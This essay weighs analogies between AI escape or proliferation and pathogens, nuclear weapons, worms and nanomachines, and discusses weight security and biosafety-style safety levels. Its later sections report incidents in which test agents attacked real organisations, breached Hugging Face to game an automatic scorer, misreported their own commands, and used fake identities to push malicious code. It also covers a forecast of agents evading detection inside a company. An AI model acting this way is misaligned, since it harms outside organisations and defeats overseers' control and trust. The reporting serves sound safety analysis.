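# Comparing the spread of AI systems with the release of dangerous technologies

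## How the analogies work and which technologies they use

A powerful AI system can leave its developer's control if someone steals it, if a company publishes it for anyone to download, or if it acts on its own and gets past the limits its operators set. There is little history of such events, so researchers, officials and journalists compare them with older dangers: pathogens that escape from laboratories, nuclear weapons that spread from state to state, computer worms, and hypothetical self-copying nanomachines. In these comparisons, "release" means that a dangerous thing leaves its keepers' control through accident, theft, publication or, for some AI systems, the system's own action. "Proliferation" means that a capability spreads to more holders, who either copy it or build it anew.

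A typical argument of this kind is that nobody can call back a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, so nobody will be able to call back an AI that has escaped. The conclusion may well be true, but the argument does not yet establish it. It leaves out why nobody can call back the virus, so readers cannot check whether the same reason applies to AI.

### What the argument needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. A familiar case and a new case are alike in certain respects, and the familiar case has some further feature, so the new case has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. The person arguing may claim that it is probable, or only that it deserves investigation, which is much easier to establish. The two cases don't have to look alike. In *Analogy*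 (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements. A virus is made of protein and genetic material and an AI model of numbers, but that difference doesn't show whether the two are analogous.

Philosophers divide the features of the two cases into three groups. The positive analogy is the features both cases share, the negative analogy is those that only one has, and the neutral analogy is those of the familiar case that the new one is not yet known to have or lack. The encyclopedia traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set the features out in a table with one column for each case. Reading across the table shows which features match, and reading down a column shows which features of that case cause others. Hesse held that a good argument from analogy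 needs a causal link between features within a case.

Counting resemblances alone is a poor way to judge an analogy, as an example from Peter Achinstein, another philosopher, shows. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. A shared feature can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of life on Mars, but the cold that the two places share hinders life.

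Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, begins instead with the familiar case alone. His test first requires a clear connection, within that case, between the shared features and the outcome. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and an analogy fails this part if a feature that the connection depends on is missing there. In his example from geometry, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To assess this analogy, Bartha would list what the proof for rectangles uses and check whether each item has a counterpart in three dimensions, regardless of how much a square otherwise resembles a cube.

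People who write about AI have reached a similar conclusion. *analogy bank for ai safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out an argument for regulating AI because governments regulate cigarettes, and makes it depend entirely on the premise that AI and cigarettes are "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways".

A virus is hard to recall because an infected person produces new virus unaided and passes it on, often before anyone has noticed the infection. By the time health officials start looking, the virus is in people they cannot list, and they cannot switch it off inside them. If the virus did not copy itself unaided, or had no hidden carriers, recall might be possible. A drum of poison that falls off a lorry is dangerous, but the poison does not multiply. The argument about AI therefore depends on whether an escaped AI has these features, or others that make recall as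 difficult.

### The four older technologies

The nanomachines in these comparisons are hypothetical molecule-sized machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, from the matter around them. The best-known fear about them, "grey goo", is that they would not stop copying themselves. Nobody has built such a machine, which weakens any inference from nanomachines to AI, because how nanomachines would behave is also conjecture.

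Pathogens are real replicators, in that they bring about copies of themselves, and doctors have centuries of experience with them. The comparison with AI usually concerns pathogens that scientists have made or altered. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, recount the two episodes that shaped the modern debate. In 2005 researchers published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2012 others published work in which they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals. Biologists call the second kind of work gain-of-function research, because it gives an organism an ability it lacked. Such research led to a moratorium and a freeze on United States federal funding that lasted until 2017.

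The nuclear comparison is mostly about proliferation and hardly at all about escape, because nuclear weapons do not copy themselves. A state has to build one or, in principle, receive one from another state, and either way the weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders in quantity.

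A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers on a network without anyone launching each copy. It is the closest of the four technologies to AI in kind, since both are software. But a worm is typically small enough to run unnoticed on an ordinary computer, unlike a large AI model.

### What gets out when an AI gets out

The word "AI" in the opening argument covers several different things, and the argument comes out differently for each.

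An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its work well. The weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. If the developer publishes the file for anyone to download and run, the model is called open-weight. Meta's LLaMA-2, released in 2023, is an example. A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and everyone else uses it by sending requests over a network. The developer can change a hosted model, watch how people use it, or withdraw it, but can do none of this to a copy of an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded.

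A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto computing hardware and runs the model, which creates a running copy. Training and running a model both take compute (computing hardware and its processing time), and the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips for both. One file can be used to start many running copies at once. Stopping all of them leaves the file intact, so whoever holds it can start again.

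An AI agent is a system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It might search the web, write and run programs, or send messages. An agent can do a lot of damage in other people's systems while its weights stay on the developer's computers. In that case, the developer can prevent further damage by stopping the model. But if the agent copies its weights to hardware elsewhere and starts the copy, that copy can keep running after the developer stops the original.

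Set out in the manner of Hesse's table, with an extra column because the new case is really two cases, the features that matter for recall look like this:

| Feature | Escaped virus | Leaked weights | AI agent acting outside its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes copies without human help | Yes, inside a host | No, people copy the file | Depends on the agent and its surroundings |
| Sits where its former keepers cannot find or reach it | Yes, in unidentified carriers | Yes, once enough people hold the file | Only if it runs on hardware the developer does not control |
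| Needs something else in order to work | Living cells | Chips to run, but only a disk to persist | Chips, for as long as it acts |

Leaked model weights do not copy themselves as a pathogen does, but their spread is still hard to stop. Klyman and Piliero write that once a developer has released a model openly, "very little can be done to prevent its widespread use". Many people keep the file on private disks, as they might keep a film, and no one can make them all delete it. Unlike a contagion, though, the weights spread because people want them, so the copies should stop multiplying when people lose interest.

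For the agent, unaided copying belongs to the neutral analogy until someone establishes what a particular agent can do and on what hardware. The opening argument is persuasive partly because it blurs the difference between the agent and a leaked file. A leaked file cannot be recalled, and a virus spreads unaided. The argument applies both properties to the agent, although neither is a given.

### From Joy's essay to the "lab leak"

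The comparison with self-copying things reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He wrote that the ability to replicate amplifies the danger of robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many".

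Joy's second argument was about access. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. Joy argued that the new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause harm that once only states could. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". This argument does not depend on his first, because a technology can be widely accessible without copying itself, or the reverse, and the two possibilities call for different precautions.

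Joy had spent 25 years working on networks and knew that programs could replicate on them out of control, but he considered this a nuisance that at worst took down a machine or a network service. He saw replication in the physical world as the serious danger. An AI model, however, spreads over computer networks, where Joy thought replication was fairly harmless. Whether he is still right depends on what the copies can do once they are running. When Joy was writing in 2000, a program loose on a network could do very little.

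Joy also drew a lesson about timing from nuclear history. In a passage that *Technology & Society Articles* quotes, he praises the Pugwash Conferences, where people have discussed arms control since 1957, and regrets that they began "roughly 15 years too late".

By 2018 the emphasis had moved from self-replicating machines to people who misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop at Oxford and the research that followed. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and non-profit groups. They describe AI as dual-use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm, and they expect it to lower the cost of attacks that used to take skilled human labour, so that more people can carry out more attacks on more targets. They cover only deliberate harm and leave accidents to the literature on AI safety, so they compare AI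 with fields that already manage misuse, above all computer security. They suggest that AI researchers borrow its practices and consider, for some work, assessing the risks before publication or giving access through a central licence.

In this picture, AI is a tool that someone picks up. In 2026, after agents under test got into outside systems, people talked of AI "lab leaks". This talk returns to the earlier picture of an escaping technology, but with an agent instead of a nanomachine. The phrase comes from virology and suggests contagion, whether or not any copying took place.

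### Which technology is closest

Grinbaum and Adomaitis prefer a comparison with biology to one with nuclear technology, mainly because nuclear materials are scarce. Uranium and plutonium are rare, international bodies monitor them, and doing harm with them takes a determined effort by a government. They say language models, the AI systems that produce text, are either openly available or increasingly easy for companies and even single researchers to develop. They cite Alpaca, a Stanford model whose makers called it surprisingly cheap to reproduce.

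They raise an objection to their own choice, which is that pathogens mostly exist in nature and act by themselves, while AI systems are made by humans and, in their view, count as agents only because people project agency onto them. They reply that the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either. Scientists made them deliberately in gain-of-function research, so an artificial origin does not set AI apart from pathogens. This reply addresses origin but not whether the thing acts by itself. An engineered virus still replicates by itself, and the comparison with escape depends on that ability.

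Grinbaum and Adomaitis mainly want a set of rules from biology, though. A US advisory board on biosecurity listed seven kinds of experiment that ought to cause concern, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrite the list for language models. Some entries carry over well. Experiments that defeat a vaccine become models that outpace the tools for detecting machine-written text, and in both cases a defence stops working. Other entries carry over in name only. Experiments that widen a pathogen's "host range" become models so cheap that more people can misuse them, but a host is the virus's victim, while these people are the ones using the model. The list may still be useful for deciding which research to review, but it is poor evidence that AI would spread as a disease does.

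Klyman and Piliero see one useful similarity between nuclear technology and AI. Making a bomb takes fissile material, and training an advanced model takes advanced chips, of which the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reject the nuclear comparison on this same point. Otherwise, Klyman and Piliero see mostly differences. Nuclear engineers can tell a power programme from a weapons programme because some steps serve only the weapon, whereas the same AI model can help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. Firms also lead AI development, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) says that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, since failures may be catastrophic and irreversible, but models spread easily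 once their weights are public.

The disagreement over scarcity is smaller than it looks, because the two analogies fit different activities. The nuclear comparison is of some use for training a leading model from scratch, which takes a scarce physical input. Biology is a better comparison for copying or adapting a finished model, which doesn't need that input. Alpaca, for example, was cheap because its makers adapted a model that Meta had already paid to train.

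Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use nuclear strategy for a different purpose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises their proposal as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power can cripple the other's critical AI infrastructure, which deters both from racing alone towards AI that surpasses human intelligence. Bartha's test is easy to apply here. Nuclear deterrence worked, so far as it did, because each side knew roughly what the other had and could strike back. The AI version requires rivals to be able to find and disable each other's projects, but a common complaint about the nuclear comparison, which Hatz also reports, is that AI is hard to detect. If a project can stay hidden, the deterrent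 lacks one of the conditions it needs.

But this argument is about how states behave towards one another, and a reader could accept it and still agree with Grinbaum and Adomaitis that models spread more like biological techniques than like bombs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add two further aims to deterrence: using AI to make the United States more competitive, and keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. The two camps disagree more directly about the second aim, which the strategy pursues by guarding chips and weights much as governments guard fissile material. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, concede in a passage Hatz cites that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim rejects the comparison with pathogens too.

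### Whether to argue this way at all

Some critics would drop most of these comparisons rather than rank them. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten from public discussion, including an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it is released and a nuclear war that everybody loses. Barnett accepts that such analogies can explain an idea, but objects that people treat them as arguments and wrongly feel they have a detailed model of how AI will behave.

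Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. One researcher had compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why the researcher chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee analogy shows that a well-raised creature could turn out dangerous, but not that this is likely. Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies for AI from researchers at Cambridge, so people have many to choose from.

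Barnett recommends that anyone arguing from past cases collect all the relevant ones and see how often the outcome occurred. For releases, this would mean including the escapes that had no lasting effect, which nobody uses as illustrations. This is good advice but hard to follow, because someone still has to decide which cases are relevant, which is the question Bartha's test was meant to answer. Otherwise, Barnett would rely on direct arguments about AI itself. His own sketch of the future, in which people shape and inspect AI systems and gradually absorb them into society, extrapolates from the trends of 2024. It also assumes that new cases will resemble familiar ones, though the familiar ones are at least AI systems.

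Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, partly defends the nuclear analogy. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found that much of what writers take from that history does not require AI to closely resemble a bomb. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, which help them specify how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. Others find warnings, and still others find encouragement to make drastic proposals for AI, because governments after 1945 seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Writers can also learn from differences between the two fields. For example, a study of nuclear inspections shows that inspectors could not check software in the same way.

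Hatz's sample leans towards works that found the comparison useful, since she left out those that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case. Her defence of analogies and Barnett's attack on them mostly concern different uses. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates predictive from conceptual reasoning by analogy, and the distinction fits this dispute well. Barnett objects to using analogies to predict how AI will behave, while Hatz defends using them to supply concepts and broaden the sense of what governments might try. Her review does not support inferring from a virus or a bomb that an escaped AI could not be recalled.

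The warnings are a harder case than Hatz allows, because a warning is also a prediction. Her main example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have taken over dangerous nuclear work. In one of the works she reviews, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that an AI plan that locks in one country's lead will look no fairer to its rivals. Their warning depends on rivals seeing the AI plan as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, and for the same reason, but not on AI resembling uranium.

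## How dangerous things leave the laboratory

A virus can leave a laboratory through a cracked drain, and a physicist can carry out a bomb design in memory. In 2026, AI agents reached computers that their developers had never meant them to access. People call all of these escapes, but they need different remedies. A laboratory can repair its drains to contain a virus and vet its staff to guard against spies, but neither measure stops an AI agent that looks for gaps in its own containment.

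### Accidents

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. The last natural case had been in Somalia the year before. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus. She died in September. Her mother caught a mild case, health officials traced and vaccinated hundreds of contacts, and there were no further cases. The official inquiry matched the virus to a strain from the laboratory and judged that it had probably travelled through a service duct. Expert witnesses in a later court case disputed that route, and nobody has established how the virus reached her.

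In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and their successors admitted the truth only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak did not spread beyond the people who had breathed in the spores.

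In August 2007, cattle in Surrey, England, came down with foot-and-mouth disease. Laboratories had kept the strain since 1967, but it no longer circulated among animals, which pointed to the research site at Pirbright, a few miles away. A government-funded institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared the site and its drains. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old pipes into the soil, and that vehicles from building works had carried the mud out. People at the site had known for years that the pipes needed replacing but had not agreed on who would pay.

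The laboratories gave no warning in any of these cases. Doctors and farmers found out when people and cattle fell ill.

The nearest AI counterpart is a test environment accidentally connected to the internet. Developers measure how well their models can hack by having them attack practice targets, and the models are supposed to have no connection to the outside world. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked three real organisations during such tests, in incidents going back to April, according to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026). Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Irregular, an outside firm running the tests, had given the models internet access by mistake. In the worst case, a model took several hundred rows of data from a live database. In another, a model published a malicious software package,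 which stayed online for about an hour and reached 15 systems. Two of the three organisations reportedly did not know they had been attacked until Anthropic called them.

The same mistake had different results depending on the model. All three models had evidence that their target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned the evidence away, and an unreleased research model stopped without being told to. A leaking drain releases whatever is in it, but the harm an AI agent does through a gap in containment depends partly on how training has disposed it to act when it finds one. Training can therefore provide some protection, though in these tests it stopped only one of the three models.

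### Theft and leaks

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, belonged to the British team at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bomb. In 1945 he gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. Fuchs confessed early the next year, after American codebreakers had read Soviet telegrams. Until then nobody at Los Alamos had noticed anything missing, because copying a design leaves the original in place. Copying an AI model's weights does too, so a theft may be discovered only when a copy turns up elsewhere.

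A thief who steals an AI model's weights gets more than one who steals a bomb design. With stolen American designs, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and make plutonium, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them only a year or two. A stolen file of weights is the finished model, and the thief needs only the hardware to run it.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them, and in July the company published LLaMA's successor, LLaMA-2, for almost anyone to use. Something similar happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers leaked a model.

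None of these leaks required a break-in. Fuchs had clearance, Mistral's customer had permission to use the model, and whoever posted LLaMA had probably received it from Meta, directly or second-hand. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, treat insiders as a serious threat in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which catalogues 38 ways of stealing weights. They also define five levels of security, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last, from amateurs to the best-funded operations of the most capable states. They judged that no AI company could yet reach the top level, and that doing so would take years and help from governments.

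Much of RAND's advice is to keep fewer copies of the weights, on fewer machines, and to let fewer people access them. This slows research, and Los Alamos had the same problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, while Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, wanted them to talk freely because the work went faster. The open discussion Oppenheimer allowed let Fuchs learn more than he would have under Groves's rules.

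The size of model weights gives them a protection that a bomb design lacks. Fuchs could carry the essentials in his head or on a few sheets of paper. The files of a leading model can be hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a developer can limit how much data leaves its computers and have time to notice a large transfer. Anthropic described a limit of this kind when it tightened its security in May 2025. Such a limit doesn't help once the developer has given the files to outsiders, as Meta had.

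A rival can also copy much of a model's capability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers send a model large numbers of questions and train their own model on its answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The accusation comes from one side of a national rivalry, but the method is well established. Even perfect security for the weights would therefore not stop a capability from spreading as long as outsiders can use the model.

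### Agents that get out by themselves

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 differs from the earlier cases because the contained models found the gaps in their containment themselves. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability, and had put them in an environment without direct internet access.

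METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in under a week, and about 700 of these agents went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face.

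In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of this to tasks that may have had no solution. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, so its agents rarely gave up.

By OpenAI's account, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing clusters, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected its partners' or customers' data.

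Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged odd behaviour inside its research network. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

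As at Pirbright, staff had seen signs of the fault beforehand. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as missed warnings, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. It adds that a system the company already used elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning as they work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the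 breach.

The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI said in July that they wanted the test solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

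The models' interest in the scorer matters for containment because it led them to tamper with records of their own actions, which a virus in a laboratory cannot do. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated misreported at least one command, always on a small scale. OpenAI's report is more reassuring, because none of the attempts it observed to falsify these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to.

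Other incidents of several kinds followed. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 122 test runs in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*, agents went beyond their instructions on the open internet. One invented several identities and tried to persuade the volunteers who run a software project to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer refused it. OpenAI disclosed a case involving Irregular that was much like Anthropic's. By September it had reported six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a system for disclosing them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Fabio Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*,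 adds Meta to the companies whose models have supposedly "gone rogue", though he is sceptical of the phrase.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent did what OpenAI had asked of it and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended and doesn't imply malice. He adds that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Woodward and Hobbhahn may both be right. The agent's motive makes little difference to containment, because Hugging Face's servers were just as exposed whether it was rebelling or trying too hard to pass a test.

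### Whether any weights left

Commentators count the escapes differently. Techdirt counted three major cases of agents evading containment by early September, while Transformer counted only the Hugging Face incident as a breakout among those disclosed by early August. The longer list in *Five Things* includes a case made public in April, in which Claude Mythos got out of its test environment and emailed an Anthropic researcher, and one at the Chinese company Alibaba, where a model got out and began mining cryptocurrency.

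*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. An agent breaks in when it enters a system it has no permission to use, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of its own environment. OpenAI's agents did both. Anthropic's models broke in but did not need to break out, because Irregular had left the way out open. The other two types, which Sourbut still classed as hypothetical as of October 2026, are full escape, in which a model would get away from its developer altogether, and insider infiltration, in which it would covertly establish itself inside an organisation.

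OpenAI's account of the incident describes agents taking credentials, code and data, but nothing in it suggests that weights left the company. The agents wrote programs that ran on Hugging Face's servers, but the models directing those programs ran on OpenAI's own hardware, so OpenAI could stop the models. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used the research model's family and locked the weights away. On 29 July it found and shut down another version it had overlooked. Government scientists had a similar surprise in 2014, when they cleared out a storage room near Washington and found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

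This evidence is fairly good, but it comes mostly from the company concerned. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. METR and Redwood looked at the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but the agents got furthest into OpenAI's own network on 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. That day, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access. The material had outlasted the agents that made it, though it was closer to a means of access than to a copy of the model.

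Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, expects in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months. In her scenario the agents would stay on the company's computers, so they would not need to move their weights. They would interfere with the systems meant to detect them and recruit later models. This corresponds to Sourbut's insider infiltration, and a disease outbreak is a poor guide to it because the agents never leave the company. Cotra stresses that this is a personal view. The forecast also extrapolates from a single jump in severity over six months, and the agents she studied were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

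The phrase "AI lab leak" covers all of these possibilities. IBTimes UK reports that security researchers have begun to use it, and writes that a pathogen needs "a host, a border, and time" while an agent needs only an open connection. But an agent also needs chips, and in July these belonged to OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face could not have continued after OpenAI stopped the models, whereas COVID-19 would have kept spreading even if every laboratory in the world had closed. The comparison with COVID-19 would be much stronger if a model had copied itself elsewhere, but nobody has reported that happening.

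Sverdlovsk is a closer match. In both cases, something dangerous got past a barrier and harmed people who had no connection with its source, but did not multiply outside. Laboratory accidents in general are also a good comparison for how the attack was detected. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the intruders, most of them failures, but OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it ended.

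### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Biologists assign work with an organism to one of four levels of containment, called biosafety levels, which determine the building, equipment and working practices. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define the levels for the United States in a manual first published in 1984. To choose a level, a laboratory considers how easily the organism infects people, how severe the disease is, how it spreads, where the organism came from and what the staff plan to do with it.

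In September 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which it modelled loosely on the biological ones, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two schemes compare as follows:

| Level | Organisms | Typical precautions | Anthropic's 2023 counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not normally make healthy adults ill | Open bench, hand-washing | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
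| 2 | Moderate risk, such as salmonella | Restricted access, cabinets for work that produces splashes or sprays | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little help beyond what a search engine gives |
| 3 | Can spread through the air and kill, such as tuberculosis | Controlled airflow, two sets of self-closing doors | Much greater risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines or textbooks, or a limited ability to act autonomously |
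| 4 | Often fatal, usually with no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated zone | Not yet defined |

Most importantly, Anthropic borrowed the condition that dangerous work requires adequate safeguards. A laboratory without level 4 facilities does not work with Ebola. Likewise, under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In 2024 it redefined each level as a set of safeguards and set separate thresholds for the abilities that would require them. In May 2025 it applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution and before it had determined whether the model needed them.

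In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 is based on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This removes much of the scheme's resemblance to biosafety, since no safety committee would let a laboratory handle Ebola on an open bench because a rival was about to do so. Anthropic could reply that one laboratory's restraint in biology does not let a less careful one take the lead, but that in AI it might. That may justify the change, but it also suggests that biosafety levels, which assume that everyone faces the same rules, were never a good model for one company's promise.

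The borrowing is also weak because biologists usually know what they are handling before they start. The manual describes known organisms and recommends a level for each. For exceptions, such as a virus that is newly discovered or that scientists have altered, it advises stricter precautions than may turn out to be necessary. Anthropic followed the same principle with Claude Opus 4. With AI, such uncertainty is normal, because developers find out what a new model can do by training it and then testing it. At OpenAI, the trouble began during training and became an intrusion during a test. The company had understandably removed the model's ordinary safeguards for that test, which made the strength of the surrounding environment matter more. It later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software that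 surround the model in its public products.

AI developers also use different barriers from laboratories, which contain viruses with suits, sealed cabinets and air pressure. A virus cannot search these barriers for flaws, but AI test environments consist largely of software, and agents that are good at finding flaws in software can find them there too. This is avoidable. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have physically isolated its test environment. OpenAI had kept an indirect link to the outside because its agents needed to install software packages. Physical isolation would make some tests less realistic, as the AI Security Institute has pointed out, so better containment would leave developers knowing somewhat less about their models.

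Laboratory accidents and AI escapes also differ in who gets hurt. People who work with dangerous organisms are usually the first to catch them, so they and their colleagues have a strong personal interest in the rules. Infected staff can also serve as an early warning. Janet Parker did not work with smallpox, but she worked in the same building. When an agent got out at OpenAI or Anthropic, nobody there fell ill, and the harm fell on other organisations, some of which did not know they had been attacked. Developers risk their reputations and their own networks but not their health, so an AI company has to use alarms and outside checks to create some of the vigilance that fear of infection creates in a laboratory.

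### Rules with legal force

The biosafety manual is formally advice, but American funding bodies require laboratories to follow it. A separate law requires anyone who holds the most dangerous organisms to register and accept inspections. In Britain, the authorities prosecuted the University of Birmingham over Parker's death, but the court acquitted it.

Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and could change them when it chose. Governments have begun to impose some requirements. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the developers still write it. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and impose fines. *Five Things* puts the staff of the Commission's AI Office at 145, fewer than a quarter of whom work directly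 on regulation and compliance.

In biology, meanwhile, the US Department of Health and Human Services banned what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research in the last week of July 2026, the same week in which Anthropic disclosed its incidents. An executive order had paused new federal funding for such work fifteen months earlier. According to the newsletter *Five Things*, the policy defines gain of function through seven categories, requires an independent outside body to approve research that is only potentially dangerous, and adds restrictions on work in "countries of concern". *Five Things* criticises some of the categories as broad enough to cover routine microbiology, such as making a harmless microbe resistant to an antibiotic.

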